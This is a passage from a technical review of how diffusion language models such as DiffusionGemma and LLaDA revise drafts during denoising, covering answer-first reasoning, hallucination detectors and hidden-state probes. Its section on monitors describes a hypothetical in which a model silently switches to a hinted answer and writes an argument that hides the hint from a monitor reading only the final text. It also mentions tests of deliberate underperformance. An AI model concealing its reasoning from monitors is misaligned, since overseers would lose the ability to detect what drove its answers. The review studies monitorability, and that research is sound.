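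Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure for companies to apply before training a model. It depends on the architecture and the training plan, so no experiment on the finished model can change the result. Engels and colleagues measured what one trained model does with its vectors. Both can be right, since a design may allow unreadable reasoning that this model hasn't developed. The disagreement is about how far the audit's result applies to other models. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that this kind of inspection can fully replace reading a model's written reasoning, and they predict, without an experiment, that it will become less effective as models grow. They also suspect that LLaDA and similar models would reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, even though their measure gives those models a low depth.

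Engels and colleagues are also cautious about whether the states can be read as words in other models. Converting the autoregressive Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma took less than 10% as many tokens as training the original, so DiffusionGemma probably inherited much of Gemma 4's way of representing words. The formula for the vectors also keeps them close to word embeddings. A model with a different design, a much larger canvas or far more training that rewards only correct answers might use its vectors in ways that the top tokens don't show. The researchers call their argument "not airtight", because even reasoning written in plain language can mislead a reader.

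A developer could remove some of this doubt by keeping the eight-token cut whenever the model runs, since the cut didn't lower the benchmark scores. A log of those tokens and their probabilities would then contain everything the vectors pass on, although the model might still use a word in an unexpected way. Reading the log would take work, because eight tokens at each of 256 positions over 12 steps come to 24,576 entries, for a finished text of at most 256 tokens.

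## Drafts that disappear from DiffusionGemma's answers

Benchmark scores can't show how an overwritten token affected a particular answer, so researchers have also followed individual runs step by step. Engels and colleagues built a viewer that displays the most likely tokens at each position after every step, and tried it on their own prompts. The follow-up researchers added another case in August.

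### Squares between 400 and 800

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and to answer before giving its reasoning. The correct answer is 8, because the squares run from 21² (441) to 28² (784). DiffusionGemma's final text gives 8, but its earlier predictions were different.

| Step | Leading predictions for the answer | Text after the answer |
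|---|---|---|
| 3 | One digit or two, about equally likely, with 12 the favourite among two-digit numbers | Two overlapping versions, one place apart |
| 4 | 9, with moderate confidence | One version, reasoning unfinished |
| 7 | 8, with high confidence | Reasoning finished |

(One caption in the audit has the two-digit version disappearing by step 6 instead of step 4, so the step numbers are approximate.)

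The answer 9 is correct if 400, which is 20², is counted, though the audit treats it as a mistake. The model may have miscounted and then corrected itself, or it may have changed its reading of "between". The reasoning it filled in uses the square roots of the two endpoints, 20 and about 28.3, and fits either count. A record of the half-written reasoning at step 4 might settle this if it included 20² in the list.

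The timing suggests that the reasoning produced the correction, since the model replaced the 9 as it filled in the reasoning. But the model also had three more passes to work on the answer directly. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the reasoning positions filled with noise during those passes and check whether the 9 remains.

Other diffusion models can also settle an answer after they settle the reasoning printed below it. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 problems in which the model must find a few numbers hidden in distracting text and calculate the result of a formula. They had LLaDA print the answer before the reasoning and recorded at which of the 256 sampling steps it wrote the answer.

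| Formula | Usual sampler | Forced left to right |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | step 10 | step 10 |
| X + Y − Z | step 13 | step 10 |
| (X + Y) × Z | step 63 | step 12 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | step 203 | step 13 |

The delay occurs because the sampler fills in the most confident predictions first. LLaDA's average confidence in its answer fell from about 99% on the easiest formula to 55% on the hardest, so the sampler filled in other positions before the answer. Even with the delay, LLaDA got almost none of the hardest problems right.

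Putting the answer first lowered LLaDA's accuracy by at most 14% in relative terms on the three benchmarks Yu and colleagues used. The drop was as large as 67% for Qwen, an autoregressive model, and 46% for Dream. Dream and DiffusionGemma both derive from autoregressive models, so the success with the squares may not be typical of DiffusionGemma.

### Two drafts in the same positions

The mixture at step 3 arose because DiffusionGemma writes numbers digit by digit. A two-digit answer takes one more position than a one-digit answer and shifts every later word one place to the right. Here is an invented example of such a sentence.

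| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit draft | There | are | 9 | square | numbers | between |
| Two-digit draft | There | are | 1 | 2 | square | numbers |

Engels and colleagues call this *sequence smearing*. From the third position onwards, the probability at each position is split about evenly between the two drafts' words. The top guesses can easily mix the drafts, as in "There are 1 square square numbers", for the same reason that a model can predict "New Angeles".

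They compare this to beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and drops the weakest as it goes. But beam search stores each candidate whole, while the per-position distributions don't record which words belong together. With two likely words at each of 20 positions, there are about a million possible combinations, and only two are the original drafts. A reader can separate the drafts in this case because one is a shifted copy of the other. Two differently worded drafts would be much harder to separate.

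Smearing can also happen without the model searching through alternatives. If the answer is equally likely to have one digit or two, a model that predicts every position accurately will put half the probability on each version. Engels and colleagues conclude only that the model was uncertain about spacing, and say the example doesn't show it storing two different meanings.

*Token smearing* is the same effect with a single word. When the team asked for a function that classifies sequences of brackets, the word "bracket" was almost certain to appear in the description at the top of the code, but its position depended on the wording around it. DiffusionGemma spread the word's probability over neighbouring positions. Line breaks spread even further. The effect was absent when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each even number is followed by its half and each odd number by three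 times itself plus one. The model can't compute a later number before it has the earlier ones, so it has no likely number whose probability it could spread.

A reader can still get a reliable total from smeared probabilities. If "bracket" has 30%, 40% and 20% at three neighbouring positions, no single position is likely to contain it. But the sum, 0.9, is the number of times the word should appear there on average, and this holds even if the positions depend on each other. Engels and colleagues estimated the length of an answer in the same way:

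$$\mathbb{E}_t[L]=\sum_{i}\bigl(1-p_t^{(i)}\bigr)$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability at step $t$ that position $i$ holds padding. They varied the number of sentences they requested about photosynthesis. The estimate after the first pass closely tracked the final length, and two passes later it was nearly perfect.

### When the first answer sticks

Engels and colleagues also saw DiffusionGemma settle on an answer before it finished reasoning and then fail to correct it, even though the reasoning supported a different one. They call this *lock-in*.

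Lock-in is especially common when the correct answer has a different number of tokens from the draft. Changing 9 to 8 affects one position, but changing 9 to 12 also means moving every later word. If the model changes only the digit, "There are 9 square numbers" becomes "There are 1 square numbers". The model has to change many positions at once, and by then it may be nearly certain about the words in them. LLaDA2.1 has similar trouble removing an extra digit. But lock-in also happens when no shift is needed, and Engels and colleagues suggest that correction may depend on the answer remaining uncertain until the reasoning has settled. The model was only moderately confident in the 9 in the squares problem, which fits this idea but is a single example.

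The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* states that the model can continuously correct its own errors. The sampler permits this, but the model's predictions also have to change for an error to be corrected. The model receives each confident prediction as input at the next step, both as a token on the canvas and in a self-conditioning vector, so an early answer can persist simply because the model keeps predicting it.

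Failed corrections are therefore easier to find than successful ones. If the answer stays at 9 but the reasoning below it reaches 8, the final text contains a contradiction. A successful correction overwrites the error, leaving no trace of it in the final text.

### A digit that becomes "Gold"

In the squares problem, the final text contains most of what is needed to understand the answer. Engels and colleagues also looked for a case where the model uses a token and then removes it. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit.

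Suppose the sequence starts with 4 and 9, and each later term is the sum of the two before it.

| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 | Term 5 | Term 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 9 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 57 |
| Required text | 4 | 9 | 1Gold | 22 | 35 | 57 |

The third term has to appear as "1Gold", but the model needs the value 13 twice, for 9 + 13 = 22 and for 13 + 22 = 35. The 3 in 35 stays because it is in the tens place.

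When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often predicted the 3 first and replaced it with "Gold" only after the later terms had settled. Sometimes "Gold" remained the second or third most likely token, so the 3 stayed in the final text. Engels and colleagues suspect lock-in here too.

They describe the 3 as "causally necessary" for the later terms. The order of events supports this, and so does the difficulty of the task, which Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do without reasoning in writing first. But they report no experiment in which they removed or changed the 3, and the same order could arise if the model works out 13 inside a single pass and uses it there to calculate 22. The 3 in the predictions would then be a by-product of that calculation, and no later step would depend on it. The model could also read "1Gold" as 13, since the prompt gives the rule.

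A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by changing the 3 in the invented sequence to a 6 before the later terms settle, so that the third term reads 16. If the model calculates from the written digit, the next terms should change from 22, 35 and 57 to 25, 41 and 66. If it recalculates everything from 4 and 9, they should stay the same. The researcher would have to change both the canvas and the self-conditioning vector, because either could carry the digit, and keep the change in place for several steps so that the model can't restore the 3. A separate run with an unrelated word in that position would show how much damage any disturbance causes.

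A similar intervention worked on the simpler letter task. When the follow-up researchers raised the probability of H, the model's second letter changed to K, the one that follows from H. This makes it plausible that the 3 had a causal role, though the two tasks involve different calculations.

A reader who has the prompt can translate "1Gold" back to 13, but the final text doesn't show the steps the model took. If an instruction told the model to delete a number instead of encoding it, a reader might not be able to recover even the value.

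### A palindrome that changes its subject

The follow-up researchers did intervene on a draft that arose on its own. They asked DiffusionGemma for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words are the same in reverse order. The canvas contained one sentence for the first few steps, then changed to another and kept it.

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft | All | leaves | fall | when | leaves | fall | all |
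| Final text | All | for | one | and | one | for | all |

The early draft isn't a palindrome, because its second word is "leaves" and its second-to-last is "fall". Swapping the fifth and sixth words would have fixed it, but the model replaced all five middle words, producing a familiar saying that meets the request. The final text contains no sign of the failed attempt. Both sentences have seven words, so the model didn't have to shift any of them, which may have made the switch easier.

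The researchers added up the probability of each sentence's words over the disputed positions. The saying's total started near zero and rose over several steps before it became the highest. This rise is visible in the full distributions, but a log of top predictions would show only the switch.

To test whether that rise mattered, they removed the probability of the saying's words from a certain step onwards, and the switch didn't happen. The rise therefore depended on the model receiving its earlier, lower-ranked predictions back. If the model had come up with the saying afresh in a later pass, the removal should have made little difference.

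This is stronger evidence of causal use than the Gold case, but it comes from one prompt. Removing one candidate also makes its rival more likely, so a useful control would remove the same amount of probability from unrelated words. Removing the saying for only one step would show how easily the model can bring it back.

Engels and colleagues suspected that DiffusionGemma can hold two sentences with quite different meanings at once, but found no convincing evidence. The palindrome is relevant here because a sentence about autumn and a saying about loyalty competed for the same positions. Adding up the probabilities of separate words can't prove that the model treated either one as a unit, but the two clearly differed in more than spacing.

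### Answers that come before their reasoning

Diffusion models don't reliably settle words in the order they appear on the page. When Engels and colleagues asked for a Python function, DiffusionGemma first wrote the outer structure, such as the function's name, and then the main loop. At the end, it added some of the variables and comments that appear above the loop. Similarly, a model could fix an answer first and then write an explanation that appears to lead to it.

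The follow-up researchers looked for this on four kinds of problem: puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, counting, hard arithmetic, and chains of several operations. They measured *commitment time*, the step after which the answer's tokens stop changing. They also replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, kept those tokens fixed at every step, and recorded how often the answer changed. For comparison, they likewise kept the model's own reasoning fixed.

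The model tended to commit to an answer later on harder problems, and replacing the reasoning with noise changed those answers more often. When noise rarely changed the answer, the model had become confident in the answer before the reasoning, whereas when noise often changed it, the model became confident only after the reasoning had settled. The written explanation may therefore contribute little to the answer on easy problems.

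The pattern may also arise because a model is usually less confident in its answers to hard problems, so any disturbance may change them, and a block of random words is a large disturbance. The comparison runs rule out an effect of freezing the text, but they contain no noise. A more specific test would insert fluent reasoning with one altered number and check whether the answer changes to match.

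An early answer matters more in LLaDA than in DiffusionGemma because LLaDA's sampler can't withdraw it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) calls a response answer-first if the sampler writes the answer before half of the reasoning printed above it. On 1,069 GSM8K problems, 15.9% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the rate to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%, though the explanations looked no less like reasoning.

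On MATH-500 competition problems, 73.9% of LLaDA's responses on a 512-token canvas were answer-first. Yeom and colleagues compared the usual sampler with one that could write only within 16 positions of the leftmost mask. The restricted sampler did not write the answer until near the end.

| Canvas length | Share of reasoning written after the answer | Reasoning tokens written before the answer | Accuracy gained by writing roughly in order |
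|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | about 49 | 9.3 points |
| 512 | 77% | about 113 | 8.1 points |
| 768 | 46% | about 223 | 1.2 points |
| 1,024 | 2% | about 317 | 0.4 points |

The third column, calculated from their percentages, shows that "answer-first" responses can still include reasoning before the answer. On the 512-token canvas, LLaDA typically had over 100 tokens of reasoning in place before it fixed the answer. Even an answer written with no visible reasoning might rest on several passes of calculation. "Answer-first" means only that the answer could no longer change while the model wrote most of its explanation. Dream, by contrast, wrote only 1% to 2% of its reasoning after the answer.

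Yeom and colleagues also tested whether early answers cause errors. They turned 640 grade-school problems into multiple-choice questions, reserved one position for the answer, and kept it masked until about halfway through generation. In a comparison run, they delayed a reasoning token that the sampler would have written at about the same time as the answer. Accuracy was higher when they delayed the answer, by 2.5 points in LLaDA, 2.2 in LLaDA-1.5 and 13.9 in Dream.

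The timing of the answer therefore matters in itself, at least in this format. But the reserved position made the models answer unusually early. Dream normally wrote its answer about 42% of the way through a MATH-500 run, but here within the first 1%. The size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary writing.

Engels and colleagues leave open the question of how often DiffusionGemma reasons after the fact, but point out that diffusion models make this easier to study. If the answer settles in one step and the explanation takes many more, the model probably didn't need the explanation to find the answer.

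### Monitors that read only the final text

If drafts can influence an answer and then disappear, someone who reads only the final text might miss something important. Engels and colleagues tested this with a public set of evaluations by Guan and colleagues. In these evaluations, a second language model, the monitor, reads everything the first model wrote, including its reasoning, and tries to detect a particular property of the first model's behaviour.

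Some of these evaluations add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the monitor should be able to find signs in the text that the model used it. Other evaluations pose problems whose solutions must use one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence of one. In a third kind, the monitor looks for signs of misbehaviour, such as the model pretending to have read a chart that the researchers had removed.

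*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the score, known as g-mean², as

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of the cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25 on average.

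The hint evaluations need many samples because a model may change its answer by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how another developer runs the same evaluations, collecting 30 responses to each question with the hint and 30 without it. The developers drop questions on which the hint has no effect. They use one group of responses to choose the questions and another to calculate the score, because reusing the same responses would favour questions on which the hint seemed to work only by chance.

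DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 got similar scores, so their final texts were about equally useful to a monitor, even though DiffusionGemma's final text omits its drafts. DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every evaluation. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this difference should have lowered DiffusionGemma's scores.

However, the comparison covers only six of the 12 datasets. Engels and colleagues excluded five because at least one of the models barely responded to the change in the prompt, and a sixth because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. Of the remaining six, three contain hints, two are about theorems, and one has the user say that the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong. The datasets on deliberate underperformance and false claims about a chart were both excluded, so the equal scores are weak evidence about deceptive models.

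The responses also spanned many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another, much as Gemma 4 writes tokens. A result that the model needs later usually has to appear in a finished canvas, where a monitor can read it. The squares, Gold and palindrome examples involve changes within a canvas, and these evaluations don't test such changes separately.

Suppose a user asks a short question with a misleading hint, and the whole response fits on one canvas. DiffusionGemma might favour answer A at step 3, switch to the hinted answer B at step 5, and then fill in a convincing argument for B that doesn't mention the hint. A monitor that reads only the final text would miss the switch. An autoregressive model can also leave the hint out of its explanation, so it would be useful to compare how often each model does this in short responses. Engels and colleagues propose new evaluations in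 which the model reasons in fewer than 256 tokens, and note that the problem would grow if future models used larger canvases.

No one has yet measured how often such cases occur. Engels and colleagues chose their examples because they were interesting, and they list the frequency and triggers of these behaviours among their open problems. Asaria and colleagues provide the nearest figure, a total for withdrawals, but they count a comma that moved one place the same way as a number that the model used and then erased.

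## Detecting false statements from the course of denoising

Reading the intermediate steps by eye is too slow to do for every answer a model gives, so several groups have used classifiers instead. These classifiers take in numbers recorded during denoising, mostly entropies, rather than the words of the drafts, and return a score for how likely the final answer is to be false.

### The shared set-up

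The researchers ask a model a question with a known answer and record the entropy of its prediction at every position and step. They then label the final answer true or false (their papers call any false answer a hallucination), train a detector on some of the labelled runs and test it on the rest. The questions usually come from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge). LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B-Instruct answer them in 64 or 128 steps.

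The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Asaria and colleagues also used for DiffusionGemma's entropies. Here it is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{false}}\ \sum_{j\,\text{true}}\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]$$

where $s$ is the detector's score, $n_1$ the number of false answers and $n_0$ the number of true ones. If three false answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two true ones score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%.

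### TraceDet: choosing the steps

*TraceDet* (Chang, Yu et al., 2025) describes three ways in which false answers arise. Sometimes the model predicts the right answer for a while but then replaces it with a wrong one. Asked which team the footballer Sean Connor played for, it predicted "Distillery", which was correct, but ended with "Newington Youth". Sometimes it moves from one wrong answer to another. Sometimes it keeps the same wrong answer. Asked for the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790, it gave Philadelphia instead of New York at steps 8, 31 and 59 and in the final text.

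TraceDet learns which steps help to tell false answers from true ones. One network takes in the entropies and gives each step a probability of being kept. The program draws a selection, sets the entropies at all other steps to zero and averages over time, which leaves one number per position. A second, smaller network turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is false. Training minimises

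$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\beta\sum_t\left[p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{\tau}+(1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-\tau}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification error, $p_t$ the probability of keeping step $t$, $\tau$ a target share of steps and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. With $\tau$ at 0.25, keeping a step for certain costs 1.39 and dropping it for certain costs 0.29, so a step has to improve the classification to earn its place. TraceDet worked best when it kept 20% to 30% of the steps.

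The method's average AUROC was 72.0% on LLaDA and 80.8% on Dream, which is 8.8 and 11.0 points above the best of seven earlier methods. Averaging the entropies gave 62.8% and 65.3%. The same network without step selection gave 69.1% and 78.4%, so most of the gain over averaging comes from training a classifier on the record, and selecting steps adds two or three points. Each test set had only 200 questions, so the standard error of a single score is about three points, but selecting steps helped in 11 of 12 comparisons.

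### DynHD: departures from an expected course

A short answer leaves most of a long canvas filled with padding, and the entropies at those positions are weak evidence of whether the answer is true. *DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out the padding and reduces each step to three numbers: the average entropy of the remaining positions, the highest entropy, and the average of the $k$ highest. The last two matter because one wrong name can have high entropy in an otherwise confident sentence.

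Some questions produce high entropies even when the answer is right. To allow for this, a network predicts from the question and the step number which three values to expect, and Qian and colleagues train it only on correct answers. The detector then receives the observed values, the expected values and the change from each step to the next, and learns a weight for each step. Two extra terms in its training concern the distance from the expected course and any rise in entropy late in the run:

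$$s_{\text{path}}=\sum_t\omega_t\sum_d|a_{t,d}-\hat a_{t,d}|,\qquad s_{\text{reb}}=\sum_t\omega_t\sum_d\max(0,\,a_{t+1,d}-a_{t,d})^2$$

Here $a_{t,d}$ is the observed value of number $d$ at step $t$ (counting forwards from the first), $\hat a_{t,d}$ is the expected value, and $\omega_t$ is the weight of the step. Suppose the expected values of the highest entropy over four steps are 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, but the observed values are 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and 1.1. With equal weights, the path score for this number is 0.275, nearly all of it from the last step, and the rebound score is 0.16. Training lowers both scores for true answers and raises them for false ones.

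DynHD averaged 84.2% on LLaDA and 84.3% on Dream. Without the padding filter, these averages fell to about 75% and 73%, so much of the score comes from ignoring empty positions. It is unclear how much the expected course, the method's central idea, contributes, because the main ablations don't include a version without it.

DynHD's lead over TraceDet is also hard to interpret, because part of the 12-point difference on LLaDA may come from the labels and the data. For TraceDet and the seven older methods, Qian and colleagues report exactly the scores that Chang and colleagues had published. But Qian and colleagues graded answers with GPT-4o-mini and used 1,400 questions for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, while Chang and colleagues graded open-ended answers with Qwen3-8B and sampled 400 questions for validation and testing.

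### DeMTS: keeping the whole record

TraceDet averages over steps and DynHD summarises positions. In *DeMTS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that both lose patterns that involve several tokens over time, such as one unstable token disturbing its neighbours, or some tokens settling while others stay uncertain. For 64 positions and 64 steps, DeMTS keeps all 4,096 entropies, whereas DynHD would keep 192 numbers.

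Position 12 may hold a surname in one answer and a comma in the next, so a detector can't treat a position as a variable with a fixed meaning. DeMTS deals with this problem in four stages.

1. It rescales the entropies within each step, so that a value shows how uncertain a position is relative to the others at that moment.
2. It distributes the positions over a small number of learned groups, according to their entropy, their place in the text and the model's internal representation of the token. Each group's weighted average over time becomes one series.
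3. It lets the groups exchange information, more strongly at later steps.
4. It analyses each series over time and passes the result to a classifier.

An added penalty stops the averaging in stage 2 from smoothing away sudden changes or reversing their direction.

DeMTS scored 87.3% on LLaDA and 87.4% on Dream. When Zhang and colleagues used raw positions instead of the learned groups, the LLaDA average dropped to 79.8%, below DynHD's published score. Keeping the full record of entropies evidently isn't enough without a way to line up the tokens of different answers. Unlike the other detectors, DeMTS also uses the model's internal representations, so its lead can't be attributed to the fuller record of entropies alone.

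The labels may also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues graded answers with Qwen3-8B, and Chang and colleagues had found that this model disagreed with human graders on 16% of HotpotQA answers. If its errors here were as frequent and fell at random across true and false answers, even a perfect detector would score no more than 84%. DeMTS scored 88% on HotpotQA with LLaDA. Either the grader was more accurate on these answers, or the detector has partly learned to predict the grader's mistakes.

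These scores show that the record predicts errors, which is only one of the four tests. An entropy of 0.69 could be an even split between "New" and "Los" or between a comma and a full stop, so the record isn't readable. The scores also don't establish causal use, since a model that lacks the information to answer a question may switch between answers and end on a wrong one without the switching having caused the error. No one could rebuild the drafts from entropies, let alone the reasoning behind them.

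### Where in the run the signal lies

Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, dispensed with training. They divided the positions at each step into those the sampler has already filled, those it is filling now and those still masked, and found that the entropy of the tokens being written separated true from false answers best. Their score adds up these entropies and gives later steps more weight:

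$$\text{TRE}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\sum_{i\in W_t}H_t(i)$$

where $W_t$ is the set of positions filled at step $t$ and $H_t(i)$ the entropy at position $i$. Of 64 steps, a token written at step 16 with an entropy of 0.1 adds 0.025 to the score, and one written at step 60 with an entropy of 2 adds 1.875.

| Method | What it keeps of the entropies | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | Each position's average over selected steps | 72.0% | 80.8% |
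| DynHD | Three numbers per step | 84.2% | 84.3% |
| DeMTS | Every position at every step, sorted into groups | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| TRE (no training) | Each token's entropy when written | 82.7% | 81.1% |

TRE needs no training, which is an advantage when the questions change. When Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on the others, TraceDet averaged 66.3%, DynHD 72.9% and DeMTS 73.5%. TRE scores 81% to 83% without labelled examples from any dataset.

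In both models, the entropy of newly written tokens stayed low and nearly flat for most of the run. When the answer was false, it rose sharply near the end. In one false answer, the invented name "Kykonos" appeared late, with a sudden jump in entropy. A score computed from only the last 30% of steps reached 82.4% on TriviaQA with LLaDA, compared with 82.2% for the full score.

The late steps may be informative largely because the sampler postpones the hard tokens, rather than because the model does anything special at the end. LLaDA writes its most confident predictions first, so a name it predicts with low confidence tends to come last. Weng and colleagues report that TRE also works with other rules for choosing which tokens to write, but that doesn't show whether the signal is still concentrated in the late steps under each rule.

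DynHD's learned weights also fall mostly on the final steps on TriviaQA with LLaDA. Yet giving every step the same weight lowered DynHD's performance by only about two points on average, and TRE's by at most 1.1. The weighting hardly matters for TRE because the early entropies are close to zero.

The steps in TraceDet's examples are spread over the whole run. This doesn't conflict with TRE's finding about steps, because TraceDet uses the entropies of all positions, including masked and padded ones, and chooses steps separately for each answer, while TRE uses only the tokens being written. The choice of tokens matters even within the same steps. Over the last 30% of the run, the average entropy of all positions scored 64.0% on TriviaQA, 18 points less than the newly written tokens. Running TraceDet on only the last 30% of steps would show whether it gains anything from the earlier ones.

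### Does the trajectory add anything to the final text?

The detectors' published baselines don't show whether the intermediate steps add information beyond the final output. Chang and colleagues compared TraceDet with the probability the model assigns to its finished answer, which scored 54.9% on LLaDA, barely above chance. But that baseline was a simple formula, while TraceDet was trained on labelled examples. A fair comparison would train the same kind of network on the final text and the last step's probabilities.

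Vazhentsev and colleagues provide better evidence. Their comparison of uncertainty scores also covered TraceDet and DynHD, and the models included DiffusionGemma and another diffusion model, ReFusion. This check is also more independent, because the DynHD, DeMTS and TRE papers share several authors. The datasets include translation and summaries as well as questions. The main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, reflects how much average answer quality improves as one discards the most suspect answers, up to half of the total. Discarding answers at random scores 0, and discarding the worst answers first scores 1.

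| Method | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DynHD | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in each token when written | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of the final text | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.16 | – |
| Likelihood combined with the trajectory | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| Comparison of several complete answers | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

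DynHD's large lead over TraceDet has disappeared. Neither trained detector clearly outperforms an untrained method that averages the model's confidence in each token when it writes that token. With DiffusionGemma, both detectors did worse than random on summaries of conversations, scoring −0.12 and −0.19.

LLaDA-1.5 answered the multiple-choice test MMLU in a single step, so there was no course of denoising for a detector to learn from. TraceDet still got its highest score there, 0.47, and the untrained confidence measure also scored 0.47. A detector built for trajectories can evidently do well using only the confidence of one prediction.

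The fourth and fifth rows of the table come closest to answering the question. The researchers estimated the likelihood of a finished text with the masking calculation used in LLaDA's training loss. This estimate requires no record of the run, but it needs masks, so it doesn't apply to DiffusionGemma. The likelihood row gives the better of two versions for each model. The researchers then multiplied a likelihood score by the number of passes and by their measure of how far the drafts differ in meaning from the final text. This raised the result by 0.07 to 0.11 in all three models, so the trajectory contains useful information that the final text and its likelihood lack.

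Most of that extra information may be simple. When Vazhentsev and colleagues combined the model's confidence as it wrote each token with this difference in meaning, the result was 0.08 better than confidence alone on Dream, but within 0.02 of it on the other three models. So the discarded drafts often add little to that confidence for detecting errors. If a model never revises, logging its confidence takes only one number per token of the final text.

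In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) ran four versions of LLaDA and Dream 20 times on each of 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks. At four moments in each run, he measured the share of the final output that the sampler had already written. A simple classifier used these four measurements from a single run to predict whether the other 19 runs on the same question would disagree with each other. Its AUROC was 0.854, compared with 0.753 for a classifier given only the model and benchmark.

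Adding the runs' timing to their final answers also improved the prediction, by 0.070 with two finished runs and by 0.040 with five. But the study has no comparison with the probabilities of the final tokens. The timing may also partly reflect the length of the output, which is visible in the final text. Among outputs of more than one token, the link between early writing and agreement was less than half as strong, and on the GSM8K math problems it wasn't statistically significant.

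Runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In 78 of the 1,600 combinations of model and question, the model wrote its output early and nearly always gave the same wrong answer. In 77 of the 78, all 20 runs agreed. The 78 cases make up 13% of all the wrong answers, and they resemble TraceDet's example of Philadelphia. Measures of instability, including the temporal semantic entropy that Wang and colleagues used on LLaDA, are least likely to catch them.

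## Looking inside the model across steps: probes, lenses and sparse features

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is at each position, but not what it is uncertain about. Its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for each position at each layer, contain much more information. LLaDA has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per state, so each denoising step produces about 131,000 numbers for every position on the canvas.

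Researchers read these states with tools they first used on autoregressive models. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts one property, such as whether the word at that position is a noun. The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to a state from an earlier layer, which gives the word the model would predict if it stopped there. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few *features* chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

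LLaDA computes its hidden states from the prompt and the canvas alone, and the standard sampler discards them after every pass. The states can therefore show what LLaDA computes from a canvas, but they carry nothing over from earlier steps that the canvas doesn't. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the final-layer states at consecutive steps on ten math problems and found similarities between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. The states are presumably this similar because the canvases at consecutive steps are also similar.

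### What a probe can read at each step

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu used linear probes to measure when different kinds of information become readable. Lu masked 40% of each Wikipedia passage of 10 to 25 tokens and had LLaDA-8B-Base fill the gaps in 32 steps. The probes used the final-layer state at each gap to predict the missing token's part of speech, its broad category (such as name, number or punctuation) or the token itself. Each of the three runs used 1,000 passages to train the probes and 200 to test them.

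| What the probe predicts | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Broad category | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact token | 13.4% | 15.5% |

Lu concludes that coarse information is easier to read than exact words throughout the run. The results in the table also change little over time. The rise for part of speech is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so nearly everything these probes can read is already present on the first pass, when 60% of the passage is visible.

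The low score for exact tokens is probably due more to the probe than to the state. A third of the test tokens never occurred in the probe's training data, so it could not predict them. The model's own output layer uses the same state, and its predictions were right about 62% of the time when they stayed the same from the first pass onwards. Lu therefore relies on the ranking of the three scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

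The model's confidence became less reliable during denoising. In one run, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 3 percentage points at the first step to about 41 midway through. This may be because the model tends to repeat the token it has already written at a position, whether or not that token is correct.

Lu also re-masked 20% of the tokens filled so far at a chosen step and let the run continue. Re-masking at the first step lowered final accuracy by about one point. At step 2, it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, 3.0 of them at positions that Lu had left alone. Re-masking at steps 15 to 18 lowered accuracy by 10 to 11 points, and where the loss was largest, 99.7% of it was at the re-masked positions. Early tokens evidently influence the words around them, but by the middle of the run those words have mostly settled.

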